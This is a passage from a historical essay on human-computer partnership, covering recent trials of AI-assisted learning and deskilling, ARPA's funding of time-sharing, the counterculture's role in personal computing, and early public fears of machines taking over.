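The study did not follow these doctors over a long period without AI, so it cannot show a lasting loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular users become less motivated and less focused when the software is off, an effect that could pass quickly. Other doctors read the evidence differently. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal.

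### Trials of learning with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested people who had not yet learned the skill. With support from the AI company Anthropic, they recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

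The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. It averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group averaged 67 percent, according to InfoQ (2026). Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and fixed them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think helped them learn.

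Results also varied with how people used the assistant. The four participants who let it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 percent. The seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent, about as well as the group without AI. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so better learners may simply have asked better questions. The trial also lasted about an hour, with the quiz at the end, so it measures how well people pick up a new skill, not whether programmers lose skills they already have.

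Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people on skills that most adults have. The second trial corrected a flaw in the first, and its results covered 585 people. One group solved 11 fraction problems with an AI assistant that had the answers, then lost it without warning for the last three problems. This group got 71 percent of the last three right, compared with 77 percent for people who had worked alone throughout. In a smaller trial on reading comprehension, the corresponding scores were 76 and 89 percent, and the AI group skipped 8 percent of the questions, compared with 1 percent for the others.

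People can hardly forget school arithmetic in fifteen minutes. The AI group had practiced less, and its members may also have become less willing to try, especially since their pay did not depend on correct answers. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and do not claim to know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, scoring 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints scored 76 percent.

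*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment that tested people on logic puzzles without AI before and after a phase in which they could ask it for help. People asked more often when help cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Here too, participants decided for themselves whether to ask.

Lasting skill loss is hard to measure. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments can measure learning but only on a small scale, while records of how people use AI at work cover far more people but don't show what they learn. The paper does not claim that AI is already widely eroding learning.

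### Staying in charge of a capable machine

In the trials by Shen and Tamkin and by Liu and colleagues, the AI was an assistant and the participants decided what to submit, but many still relied on it to do the thinking. Even at this fairly low level of automation, an ambulance dispatcher who only approves her computer's suggestions may gradually lose the ability to recognise a bad one. Any plan that keeps a person in charge of a capable machine relies on that ability. Anthropic likewise writes in its summary of the programming trial that people will need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes settings.

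This is also a problem for Licklider's division of work. If scientists learn to judge results partly by plotting them, a computer that does all the plotting takes away some of their training.

One reply is that skills shift instead of vanishing. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accounting software, which let professionals move from doing calculations to finding better bookkeeping and tax strategies. Few people want accountants to return to manual calculation. None of the trials tested whether AI users had improved at something else, such as instructing an AI system or checking its work, so they cannot rule out such a shift.

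The reply works if people can do the new job without the old skill. An accountant can check a total with a second program, but a programmer who checks AI-written code has to understand it. The quiz results on finding errors suggest that people gain this understanding partly by making and fixing errors themselves, though the evidence comes from one small trial. Liu and colleagues argue similarly that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even though a calculator can do fractions.

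Whether a skill survives may also depend on how people practise. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025, and linked them to two international competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns fit the idea that qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to practise better and exclude those who use it instead of practising. The study is observational, so dedication could explain some of this. But it also shows how two programmers can produce the same work with AI when only one of them has learned how to do it, a difference an employer would discover only by testing them without AI.

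A regular period of work by hand, as Bainbridge suggested, would provide such a test and some practice too. If the dispatcher chooses crews unaided for one hour in eight, she will make about four more wrong choices per thousand ordinary calls, using the invented success rates from earlier (94 percent for her and 97 percent for the computer on ordinary calls, 85 and 40 percent on unusual ones). If she would do no better than the computer on unusual calls without this practice, the hour by hand prevents more wrong choices than it adds once she handles at least nine unusual calls for every thousand ordinary ones.

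## How did interactive computing win support?

The studies of supervision and lost skill all assume that a person can sit with a computer for hours. In 1960, batch processing still prevented almost everyone from doing so. Licklider and Engelbart needed funding for a different way of using computers, and most of it came from the US Defense Department.

### Money meant for command systems

The Defense Department had founded ARPA, its Advanced Research Projects Agency, in 1958 to prevent more surprises like the Soviet satellite Sputnik. In 1961 the Kennedy administration asked for better command and control, the systems through which commanders learn what is happening and direct their forces, and ARPA commissioned a study. Kita found that the study group took automated command and control as the ultimate goal and never mentioned time-sharing, in which one computer serves many users at once.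 But the group also thought that people overrated what computers could do, and that a commander's staff would still have to do most of the information processing.

Licklider took over ARPA's command and control research in October 1962 and formed the Information Processing Techniques Office out of it. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the office's budget grew from $9 million in 1962 to $15 million in 1965 and $23 million in 1970. This was small next to SAGE's estimated cost of $8 billion to $12 billion, but large for computer research. Robert Taylor, who became the office's third director in 1966, recalled in his preface to Digital Equipment Corporation's *In Memoriam* (1990) that its budget exceeded what all other government-supported agencies together gave to computer research.

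Licklider could also spend the money with few obstacles. A manager with a good idea had to convince only the head of the office and the head of ARPA, and no panel of outside scientists reviewed the proposals. Each director in the 1960s could choose his successor. Kita reports that eight of the first nine organisations Licklider funded were working on time-sharing. In 1963 he wrote to his researchers that the military greatly needed solutions to the problems they would encounter, but he did not explain why it needed time-sharing.

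### One computer, many users

In a time-sharing system, a clock interrupts the running program after a fraction of a second. A supervisory program records where that program stopped, so that it can resume later, and gives the next user a turn. This works because people spend most of a session reading, typing and thinking. Suppose 30 people are at terminals, a turn lasts a fifth of a second, and each person needs the processor a tenth of the time. On average three programs are competing for it, so each gets a turn about every 0.6 seconds. If all 30 people start long calculations together, each gets a turn only every six seconds, which is too slow for anyone to feel that they have the computer to themselves.

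Sharing also made economic sense, because the power of a large computer then rose with the square of its price. Thirty people who pooled their money could buy a computer 30 times as expensive as any of them could afford alone. It would be 900 times as powerful, so each would get 30 times as much computing even if they all calculated at once. Taylor remembered that most manufacturers and computer centre directors still called time-sharing an inefficient use of the machine. Switching between programs does take time that a batch system spends on calculation, but these critics counted only the computer's time, while Licklider also counted the hours people lost waiting.

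Kita doubts that Licklider wanted people to share a computer mainly to save money. Licklider had written in 1962 that it was no longer wholly uneconomic for one person to think with a medium-sized computer. He also wanted people to share what the computer stored, as they would in the "thinking centers" of his 1960 paper, so they had to use the same machine.

The largest of these projects was Project MAC at MIT, which according to the National Research Council received $25 million from 1963 to 1970. The initials stood for Man and Computer, Machine-Aided Cognition and Multi-Access Computer. The project started with MIT's existing system, which served 24 terminals across the campus in 1964 and later 160, though only 30 could be in use at a time. Its researchers wanted more power and better protection for users' data. IBM would not modify its machines, so in 1965 they began a new system, Multics,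 with General Electric and Bell Laboratories. They completed it in 1969, and it eventually supported 1,000 terminals, with 300 in use at once.

Bell Laboratories withdrew in 1969, when it realised that a commercial product was still many years away. Two of its researchers, Kenneth Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, then developed the much simpler Unix, which ran on cheaper computers.

### Sketchpad and the price of sharing

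Shared computers handled typed text well, but the most impressive human-computer partnership of the early 1960s, Ivan Sutherland's Sketchpad, ran on the TX-2, a computer that one person had to himself. Its designer, Wesley Clark, had argued unsuccessfully against time-sharing at MIT because he thought it had a serious limitation. Clark built his computers for people who worked directly with a screen.

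To draw a regular hexagon in Sketchpad, the user sketched a rough six-sided figure with the light pen, put its corners on a circle and told the computer to make the sides equal. The computer then shifted the corners until both conditions held. The user could fill the screen with copies, and if he changed the original, every copy changed too. He could state a goal, as Licklider had wanted, and see at once whether he liked the result. This was possible in 1963 because people can state geometric goals exactly, which they can do for few of the problems Licklider wanted to help with.

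Engelbart asked for a local computer with an interactive workstation, but Licklider had him connect a display to a computer in Santa Monica, hundreds of miles away, which another contractor was converting to time-sharing. Engelbart later called that first year "very unproductive". Kita concludes that Licklider's reputation as the father of graphical, interactive computing does not fit the early 1960s. That is a fair description of Licklider's spending, but he greatly admired Sketchpad and in 1964 chose its creator, Sutherland, to succeed him. Sutherland made computer graphics one of the office's priorities.

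Sutherland did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. People were discussing a semi-automatic laboratory in which a mathematician and a computer would prove theorems together, and he asked what use the laboratory would be once a machine could prove them alone. He predicted that in the distant future interest would shift to computers that sense the world and act on it directly. Kita contrasts this with Licklider's scepticism about full automation, but the two men differed less than that suggests, because Licklider had also conceded dominance in the distant future to machines.

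### Communicating through a computer

By 1968 Licklider had begun to emphasise what shared computers could do for groups. In *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968), he and Taylor predicted that within a few years people would communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face. They defined communication as "cooperative modeling". Each person comes to a project meeting with their own mental picture of the project, its purpose and its progress, which nobody else can inspect. People understand one another when they compare these pictures and bring them into some agreement, which is easier if everyone can see and change the same model. A computer could store such a model and show the effects of each change.

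Licklider and Taylor's evidence was a project review that Engelbart had organised. The participants sat around six screens and used mice to point at outlines and files that they had kept in the computer since the project began. By Licklider and Taylor's own estimate, the group did in two days what might normally have taken a week. Because everyone was in the same room, the meeting shows that a shared screen can help people who are face to face, but it provides little evidence about whether people can do without meeting.

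They also estimated what it would cost for people in different cities to work this way. For each hour, they allowed $5 for processing, $3 for long-distance transmission and $1 for software. A console and storage for personal files would add $1.70 an hour for someone who used them 160 hours a month, or $6.80 for someone who used them 40 hours. At 40 hours a month, the total was about $16 an hour, roughly what they calculated for a day trip from Boston to Washington. The cost of processing was halving every two years, so they expected it to fall below 65 cents within six years. Transmission was getting cheaper much more slowly and would soon be the largest cost. They therefore proposed a network in which computers at each site would combine many users' short messages on the same line. ARPA was already planning such a network for 14 computers, which became the Arpanet. Taylor had started the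 project to connect the groups of users that had formed around the time-sharing systems.

Licklider and Taylor counted perhaps half a dozen of these communities, and the leading systems had served about a thousand people altogether. They warned that the network might widen differences in intellectual opportunity if only a favoured part of the population could get on line.

Licklider and Taylor also imagined a program called OLIVER that would act for its user on the network. It would take notes, keep track of whom he considered important and what he would do for them, and handle minor matters that did not need his attention. This is an early description of an agent, and it appears in a paper about cooperation between people. They did not discuss who would decide which matters were minor.

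### From ARPA to Xerox

Taylor later became associate manager of the computer science laboratory at Xerox PARC, the research centre that several of Engelbart's engineers had joined. He knew the leading researchers from his years at ARPA and recruited many of them. One was Alan Kay, who had done his doctoral work at the University of Utah with ARPA support. In his thesis Kay described a computer that a person could use without becoming a programmer and that would be cheap enough to own, "like a grand piano". He later imagined a notebook-sized version and called it the Dynabook, but nobody could build one at the time.

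In 1973 PARC produced the Alto, a computer larger than a notebook but still designed for one person at a time. It had a graphical screen and a mouse, and a local network called Ethernet linked it to the other Altos in the building. This largely settled the conflict between sharing and good displays, because each user had their own processor to keep the screen responsive and could still exchange information over the network.

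The Alto's designers had different users in mind than Engelbart did. According to the National Research Council, they designed it for children from the age of five or six, and for secretaries, librarians, architects and musicians. The Alto kept Engelbart's mouse and windows but did not require the long training that his system did.

Xerox never sold the Alto successfully. Steve Jobs of Apple saw it on a visit in 1979 and used many of its features in the Lisa of 1983 and then in the Macintosh, and Microsoft followed with Windows. ARPA's money helped shape what people saw on the screen, but microprocessors, which put a whole processor on one chip, had by then made small computers cheap enough for them to buy. Hobbyists had been building their own since the 1970s.

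### Did the cooperative vision dominate?

The encyclopedia entry *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett* traces the essential features of modern personal computing to his inspiration. Even if this is right, it concerns his influence on later machines. The vision dominated computing in the 1960s and 1970s only if it guided how most of the money was spent or how most computers were used.

ARPA's office funded artificial intelligence as well as interactive computing. Four of the first nine organisations Licklider funded also received money for AI. The National Research Council reports that about a third of Project MAC's annual budget of $2.3 million went to AI, with few specific objectives. That budget is probably from an early year, because the project's $25 million over seven years implies a higher average. From the 1960s to the 1990s ARPA provided most of the country's support for AI. Part of it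 went to the Stanford Research Institute, where ARPA also funded Engelbart's work on augmentation. The institute opened an AI centre in 1966, which aimed to build automatons that could gather information in a hostile environment and developed a robot called Shakey.

Kita argues that Licklider's AI grants were part of his vision because AI would make computers easier to talk to. That argument fits speech recognition, which Licklider had wanted for military commanders and on which ARPA began spending $3 million a year in 1971, but it does not fit a robot meant to operate where no person could.

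Businesses mostly used computers for work that was not interactive. In 1967 twenty firms were competing to sell time-sharing services in a market worth $20 million. That was little more than 1 percent of the sales of computers and related equipment in 1960, which were $1.5 billion and grew to $10.5 billion by 1970. The $20 million leaves out the systems that universities and companies ran for their own staff, but the gap is very large. Licklider and Taylor themselves wrote in 1968 that computers did mainly "informational housekeeping", such as payrolls and bank balances, which suited batch processing well.

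Time-sharing then spread quickly, and by the mid-1970s almost every large computer sold included it. This is better evidence of support for the technique than for the vision behind it. American Airlines' reservation system Sabre, which IBM developed from its experience with SAGE, had already put clerks on line in the 1960s. Kita points out that the clerks all followed the same fixed procedure. The computer answered them immediately but did not help them think through a problem.

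The military wanted results it could use. In 1969 Congress forbade the Defense Department to fund research without a direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function. The law was short-lived, but it encouraged ARPA to favour projects with quick applications. Licklider found the office much changed when he returned to run it in 1974 and 1975. According to Telepolis, ARPA's director did not let him choose his successor and picked a colonel instead, and command and control then replaced interactive computing as the office's main concern.

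For a little over ten years, the vision of man-computer symbiosis dominated research on how people interact with computers, a fairly small field. In the 1980s it prevailed on a far larger scale, in the design of personal computers that respond at once and leave the next step to the user. It never dominated AI research, military systems or routine business processing such as overnight payroll runs. Most personal computers gave their owners little help with formulating problems, which was Licklider's first aim. The spreadsheet, an idea that came from two students who had worked on Project MAC, was an exception. It let a manager change one assumption about next year's sales and immediately see the effect on profit.

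## How did the counterculture shape personal computing?

By the early 1970s researchers funded largely by the Defense Department had built most of what people now expect from a personal computer, but few outsiders had seen it. The counterculture, a loose movement of young Americans who rejected the Vietnam War, large institutions and conventional careers, was an unlikely group to take it up. Its members saw computers as tools of government and corporate power, according to the Computer History Museum's *Community Memory terminal at Leopold’s Records, Berkeley, California*. But a few writers and engineers in or near the movement came to see the computer as a tool for individuals, and they changed Engelbart's idea as they passed it on.

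### Brand's tools

Stewart Brand, who had helped with the cameras at Engelbart's 1968 demonstration, started the *Whole Earth Catalog* that year and edited it until 1971. He promised "access to tools" to readers, many of them in rural communes, who wanted to depend less on institutions. The catalogue reviewed wood stoves, plans for domes, books on farming and cybernetics, and a Hewlett-Packard desktop calculator that cost several thousand dollars, and told readers where to get each item. Brand counted books as tools alongside axes, much as Engelbart had counted language and methods among a person's means. But Brand's readers chose their own tools and taught themselves, whereas Engelbart wanted to redesign the tools and train the users at the same time.

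Brand (1972) turned to computers in *Spacewar*, a *Rolling Stone* article that described an evening at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, where two dozen people competed at a game in which spaceships fire torpedoes at each other on a screen. Steve Russell and some friends had written the game at MIT in 1962 because a new computer with a display was sitting idle. Nobody had planned it, and Brand thought it was a better guide to the future of computing than any plan. It responded to its players immediately, encouraged them to rewrite it and brought them together. It also ran best on a computer of its own and disrupted shared machines, on which Licklider's projects had spent most of their money.

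Brand also met a laboratory employee who used the computer at night to work out who owed what in his commune, a job that had taken him hours every month and now took half an hour. Brand mainly argued that nobody would know what computers were good for until ordinary people had them. So far, he wrote, only rich and powerful institutions had been able to afford computers, and they had developed them mainly for bookkeeping, sorting and control.

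### Illich and Nelson

Ivan Illich, a former Catholic priest who had become a critic of modern institutions, claimed in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) that people had spent a hundred years testing the hypothesis that machines can replace slaves, and that the experiment had failed. His test for a good tool was whether anyone could use it easily, as often or as seldom as they liked, for a purpose of their own. The telephone passed because callers choose whom to ring and what to say. He called a society with such tools "convivial", and Mars Hill Audio's *Convivial is beautiful* quotes his definition of conviviality as "individual freedom realized in personal interdependence". Engelbart's system would have failed the test because of the training it required.

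Illich's book is about society in general, with little about computers. It affected computing mainly through the engineer Lee Felsenstein, who owed it a great deal, according to bleu255's *Convivial Computing*. In the mid-1970s he subtitled his plan for a home terminal "a convivial cybernetic device", and he later designed the Osborne-1, an early portable computer.

Ted Nelson, who had coined the word "hypertext" for linked writing of the kind Bush imagined, took nearly the opposite view of training. In 1974 he self-published *Computer Lib* and *Dream Machines* as a single volume with two front covers. In *Computer Lib*, Nelson (1974) told readers that any nitwit could understand computers, and that they had to do so now because the gap between ordinary people and specialists was widening dangerously. His slogans, collected in Whiki's *Nelson 1974*, include "Computer power to the people!"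 and "Down with cybercrud!", his word for using computers to put things over on people. *Dream Machines* presented the screen as a new medium for reading, writing and pictures.

According to *Ted Nelson* (dusan, 2012), Nelson said in the 1987 edition that Brand's catalogue had inspired him. A division of Microsoft Press published that edition, with a foreword by Brand.

### A terminal in a record shop

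Others in the movement tried to put a computer to use. In 1970, the programmer Pam Hart helped write a program to coordinate protests at Berkeley against the American invasion of Cambodia. Her group then moved to a warehouse in San Francisco, took the name Resource One and planned a shared database for the city's volunteer help lines. Borrowing and buying computer time did not work, so they persuaded Transamerica to give them a used XDS 940, a time-sharing computer that had cost $300,000 new. They also borrowed $8,000 from the $20,000 that Brand had given away at the party to close his catalogue. Hart told Brand that people were less interested in how to use computers than in "how they're used against them".

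Resource One built its alternative to institutional computing on an XDS 940, the same model that ran Engelbart's 1968 demonstration. The computer's time-sharing design came from a Berkeley project funded by ARPA, a military agency.

The group then needed something to put in the database. In *Community Memory*, Felsenstein remembers county librarians telling the group it looked like a library with nothing on its shelves. Efrem Lipkin, another member, suggested putting a terminal in a public place to see what people would add. Felsenstein was doubtful because he thought it would need the backing of community organisations. In 1973 they installed a teletype, a kind of electric typewriter connected by telephone line, at the top of the stairs leading to Leopold's Records in Berkeley.

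Visitors to a Community Memory terminal could, without training, type a message and attach keywords that others could search for. The machine printed ten characters a second, so a 300-character message took half a minute. IEEE Spectrum's *An Early Door to Cyberspace* reports that people advertised apartments and music lessons and asked where to find a decent bagel, and that for many of them it was their first contact with a computer. The service returned in the 1980s with new terminals and shut down in 1992. The Computer History Museum's *Community Memory records* attributes the closure to a shortage of money and inconsistent marketing.

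### The Homebrew Computer Club

Fred Moore, an antiwar activist, had signed for $15,000 of Brand's party money and ran the meetings on how to spend it. In 1975 he and the engineer Gordon French invited people who were building their own computers to French's garage in Menlo Park. According to the first newsletter of the Homebrew Computer Club (1975), 32 people came on 5 March. They talked mostly about the Altair, a computer kit that a small company in Albuquerque sold for about $400.

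The Altair belonged to its owner but was much harder to use than the terminal in the record shop. Buyers soldered it together, and the basic kit had 256 bytes of memory, enough for only 256 characters of text. By April the Homebrew Computer Club had about 60 members, and its second newsletter told them they would have to learn machine language, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out directly. Moore expected people to use home computers in "unconventional ways", most of which nobody had thought of yet.

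As the club grew, it moved to the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, a federally funded physics laboratory. According to *Len Shustek on the Homebrew Computer Club*, Shustek, who worked there and had been in the garage, helped arrange the move. Steve Wozniak showed members the circuit for what became the first Apple computer, and he later wrote that without computer clubs there would probably have been no Apple. Members also shared software freely, which led Bill Gates to complain in an open letter in early 1976 that most hobbyists who used his company's programming language for the Altair had not paid for it.

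### A bicycle for the mind

Steve Jobs, who founded Apple with Wozniak, described the computer as a bicycle for the mind. Asked in a 1990 interview with the Boston public broadcaster WGBH why the machine mattered, he recalled an article that ranked animals by the energy they used to travel. The condor used the least and humans ranked about a third of the way down, but a person on a bicycle easily beat the condor. Jobs concluded that people can build tools that multiply their abilities.

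The article was almost certainly *Bicycle Technology* (Wilson, 1973), published in *Scientific American*. Wilson took a graph of energy use against body weight, which Vance Tucker of Duke University had compiled for animals and machines, and added a point for a cyclist. A walking person uses about 0.75 calorie to move each gram of body weight one kilometre, and a cyclist about 0.15. A 70-kilogram person would therefore use about 525 kilocalories walking ten kilometres and about 105 cycling the same distance. The cyclist was the most efficient of everything on the graph.

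Jobs got some details wrong. He thought he had been about twelve, but he had just turned 18 when the issue appeared, and HPCDan's *A {Racing} Bicycle for the Mind* (2022) points out that Wilson's graph has no condor. Mirkin's *Bicycles Are Most Energy-Efficient* says that Tucker had ranked the condor first among unaided animals, so Jobs may have combined two accounts. The cyclist's lead also depends on the comparison, since a later chart in Scientific American puts the cyclist in line with the trend for swimming animals, so a fish of the same weight would do about as well.

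A bicycle is a good image for augmentation because the rider supplies the power and steers. In Licklider's terms, the rider is a mechanically extended man rather than a partner in a symbiosis, since the bicycle does not help decide where to go. The factor of five does not carry over from cycling to thought, and no one had measured an equivalent gain for computer users.

Others drew a different lesson from the same number. Wilson wanted cities to make room for bicycles so that rich countries would use fewer cars and less fuel. Illich (1978) also gave the 0.15-calorie figure in *Energy And Equity*, and he valued the bicycle partly because it was cheap and slow. He calculated that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year driving his car, caring for it and earning the money to pay for it. In return he travelled 7,500 miles, less than five miles an hour. Illich thought a tool that became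 too fast or too expensive began to take time from its users.

Jobs dropped this limit. In the same 1990 interview he compared shared computers to passenger trains and personal computers to cars, because owners no longer had to convince anyone else that they needed one. He set aside the environmental side of the analogy. Watters, in *Derailleur of the Mind*, objects that efficiency and productivity remained the goal and Apple only brought them from the office into the home. That is a fair criticism of the advertising, but the commune accountant had already used a computer at work to save himself time, and few people would call that a defeat for the counterculture.

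### From trained teams to untrained owners

Between Engelbart's demonstration and the Macintosh of 1984, people stopped sharing a computer and, in a separate change, stopped needing much training to use one.

| System | Who used the computer | What they had to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Engelbart's NLS, 1968 | A laboratory team, on one shared machine | Chorded keys and a large vocabulary of commands |
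| Community Memory, 1973 | Anyone who walked in, on one shared machine | A few commands |
| Altair, 1975 | A single owner | Soldering and machine language |
| Macintosh, 1984 | A single owner | Pointing at menus with a mouse |

Jobs described the Macintosh as a computer for people who wanted to use one without first spending six months learning how. He said it had not come sooner because a computer that is easier to use has to be more powerful, since it uses much of its processing to make itself easy to use. The need for training therefore disappeared partly because processors got cheaper, and not only because Apple cared more about beginners than Engelbart did.

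Engelbart had proposed augmenting people's abilities through artifacts, language, methodology and training. The Macintosh brought far better artifacts to far more people but left the other three mostly to chance. Nelson's hope that ordinary people would understand computers faded too, since the new users did not have to understand them and seldom wrote programs, unlike the players of Spacewar, who had changed the game as they went along.

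The loss of sharing was partly temporary. Jobs admitted in 1990 that personal computers had left their users as "islands", and his next company, NeXT, was trying to connect them. He described a project mailbox at NeXT that sent every message to about twenty people, each of whom might read thirty a day. He read the messages too, and coached people when he thought they were off track. By his account this cut meetings by at least half, though he had an interest in saying so because he was selling the machines. Engelbart's laboratory had worked in a similar way through its Journal more than fifteen years earlier.

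### How much did the movement cause?

Cheap processors would have put small computers on the market without the counterculture. Brand reported in 1972 that calculator makers were bringing computing to the public, to the surprise of the researchers he interviewed. Intel had designed its first microprocessor for a Japanese calculator company, and the Altair came from a firm that had sold calculators until a price war nearly ruined it. A French company was selling a computer with a microprocessor in 1973, two years before the Homebrew club first met. Of the three best-known ready-built home computers of 1977, only Apple's came out of the club. Commodore had made typewriters and calculators, and Tandy, which owned the Radio Shack stores, at first sold more computers than Apple.

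The reasons people bought the machines were also ordinary. Jobs credited the first explosion in sales to spreadsheets and the second to desktop publishing.

John Markoff, a technology reporter, makes the strongest claim for the counterculture's influence in *What the Dormouse Said* (2005). He traces the personal computer to the few miles around Stanford that held Engelbart's laboratory, the artificial intelligence laboratory, antiwar groups and experiments with LSD, and he shows that the same people often moved between them. Engelbart himself had taken LSD in a study of creativity. Brand guessed, without data, that half or more of computer scientists were "heads", or drug users.

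These connections were real, but they do not show that the counterculture shaped personal computing. Many young engineers near San Francisco in 1970 would have known protesters and drug users whatever they were building. MIT had plenty of ARPA money and the Boston region made many small computers, yet Boston did not become the centre of the personal computer industry. The counterculture could explain that difference, but so could the supply of parts, since Intel and most of the other chip companies were near Stanford.

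Fred Turner, a media historian, focuses on how the public meaning of computers changed. In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), he separates the New Left, which sought political change, from the "New Communalists", who left for communes and hoped to change society through small-scale tools and a new consciousness. He argues that the second group shared more with Cold War research laboratories than it knew, including informal teamwork and a habit of seeing people and machines as parts of one information system. Stewart Brand brought the two worlds together through his publications and meetings, which made computers look like tools of personal freedom.

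Turner's account fits the history of funding better than Markoff's, and Brand's article supports it. Brand praised the "astonishingly enlightened research program" at the top of the Defense Department and quoted Alan Kay's opinion that ARPA had paid for 90 percent of the good work in computer science. Turner's distinction works less well for Community Memory and Homebrew. Hart's program grew out of a political protest, and Moore had opposed the draft, so the activists who did most to bring computers to the public were closer to the New Left than to the communes, and Markoff gives them more of the credit they deserve.

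In *The Californian Ideology* (1995), the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron criticized this tradition as a mixture of San Francisco bohemianism and free-market economics. Its believers, they wrote, credited computing to rebellious individuals and opposed state interference. They pointed out that public money had paid for much of the technology and that amateurs had given away much of the rest. The history of Resource One supports both points. But their criticism fits the 1990s better than it fits the people who started the tradition, because in 1972 Brand had told a large popular readership who was paying for the technology.

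The movement probably had little effect on when small computers arrived or what they cost. Its influence is clearer in what people expected from them. Brand, Nelson and the Homebrew members assumed that the person at the keyboard should decide what the computer was for, and Jobs adopted that idea and advertised it. Licklider and Engelbart had wanted the same for scientists, commanders and trained professionals, but neither had tried to persuade the general public.

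## Did the cooperative vision displace fears of machine takeover?

If Brand, Nelson and the Homebrew members changed what people expected from computers, the cooperative vision they spread might also have changed what people feared. According to the displacement claim, many people in the 1950s expected machines to take over, and this fear faded over the next few decades because Licklider, Engelbart and their successors offered a better future in which people and computers work together. But the fear could have faded for some other reason, or never faded at all.

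If the cooperative vision displaced fears of machine takeover, surveys should show the fear falling after 1960, and fastest after the late 1970s, when ordinary people first bought interactive computers. People who used computers should have feared them less than people who did not. The fear should also have stayed low when artificial intelligence improved, because people would already have had a better picture of the future.

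"Takeover" can mean that machines take people's jobs, or that they outthink people and end up in charge. Much of the evidence from the 1950s concerns jobs.

### Giant brains

In February 1946 the US War Department showed reporters ENIAC, an electronic computer that calculated a shell's path in 20 seconds, ten seconds less than the shell would spend in the air. Martin (1995) examined 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles about the machine. Headlines called it a wonder brain and a robot, and one newspaper described it as a "mathematical Frankenstein". John Mauchly, one of its inventors, told reporters that it did not replace original thought. The physicist Douglas Hartree complained to the London *Times* about the phrase "electronic brain". According to Martin, the press kept using such images until the early 1960s.

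Martin worked mainly from headlines and had no surveys from the 1940s, so her study is better evidence of what newspapers printed than of what their readers believed. Office workers do seem to have worried. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases that the historian Charles Yood found in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, a boss shouts at an employee that he isn't paid to think, because the company has an electronic brain for that.

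### The case for displacement

Licklider's paper is weak evidence that the cooperative vision displaced fears of machine takeover. He conceded that machines would dominate in the distant future, so his argument gave readers no reason to stop worrying. He also published in an engineering journal, which few office workers who feared machines would have seen. The funding of interactive computing is weak evidence too, because the office that paid for it also paid for artificial intelligence.

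Everyday experience with computers is a more promising explanation. Someone who works with a spreadsheet all day learns that it does nothing until they type. Advertisers encouraged this view, and Elish (2010) analysed more than 500 magazine advertisements from 1984 to 1987 that presented the personal computer as a household object. An earlier survey of scientists also supports this explanation. Spinrad (1965), in *The computer and you*, reported that the heaviest users were the most convinced that they would come to use computers more, although some users feared that their thinking might suffer. But people may have become heavy users because they already liked computers, and someone can use a machine every day and still fear where it will lead.

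People also saw computers as tools before they had used one. Morrison (1983), in *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, recalls a North American study in which people regarded computers either as "beneficial tools of mankind" or as "awesome thinking machines". According to Martin, the survey took place in 1963, when time-sharing was confined to a few laboratories. Anyone claiming that the cooperative vision displaced fear would have to show that the favorable view grew at the expense of the fearful one.

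### IBM and the obedient machine

Manufacturers had begun trying to reassure the public before Licklider wrote. Ensmenger (2010), in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, describes IBM's efforts from the early 1950s to persuade people that computers were not about "to take over the world's affairs from the human inhabitants". IBM helped sponsor *Desk Set*, a 1957 comedy in which Spencer Tracy installs a computer in Katharine Hepburn's reference library. The machine malfunctions when a technician asks it about the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu, and Hepburn's character repairs it with a hairpin. Ensmenger points out that a second computer in the film goes to the payroll department, where nobody like Hepburn's character defends the clerks.

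IBM's best-known reassurance was that a computer does only what people program it to do. IT Jungle (2014) reports that orders for the IBM 701 dried up because buyers feared for their jobs, and that IBM then suspended its research on artificial intelligence and sent out its salesmen with this message. The article gives no source, and its dates are doubtful because the 701 came out in 1952, before the field got its name in the mid-1950s. A chess program is a more likely cause of the suspension. IBM had let an employee use an early 704 computer for the program, hoping to show businesses that computers could solve hard problems. Stockholders objected that money was being wasted on games, and sales executives worried that customers would find the machines too threatening to buy.

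IBM did not invent the phrase. The mathematician I. J. Good (1962) remembered it as a cliché at scientific meetings, where people added "except when it goes wrong". Journalists repeated the idea. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man*, told *Fortune* readers that a machine could do nothing original until someone had painstakingly told it how.

This message was almost the opposite of Licklider's, since he had wanted to remove the limitation that IBM offered as a guarantee of safety. Some personal computing enthusiasts also attacked the guarantee. Creative Computing (1977), a collection from a hobbyist magazine, called it "the stupid computer myth" and described it as damaging because it limited what people tried to do.

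The guarantee was also weaker than it sounded, because a machine can follow its design and still surprise its designer, as Ashby's homeostat had. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, made this point in *Science* in May 1960, two months after Licklider's paper. He warned that learning machines could outdo their makers and act too fast for anyone to intervene. People had therefore better be sure, he argued, that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted.

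### Machines that disappointed

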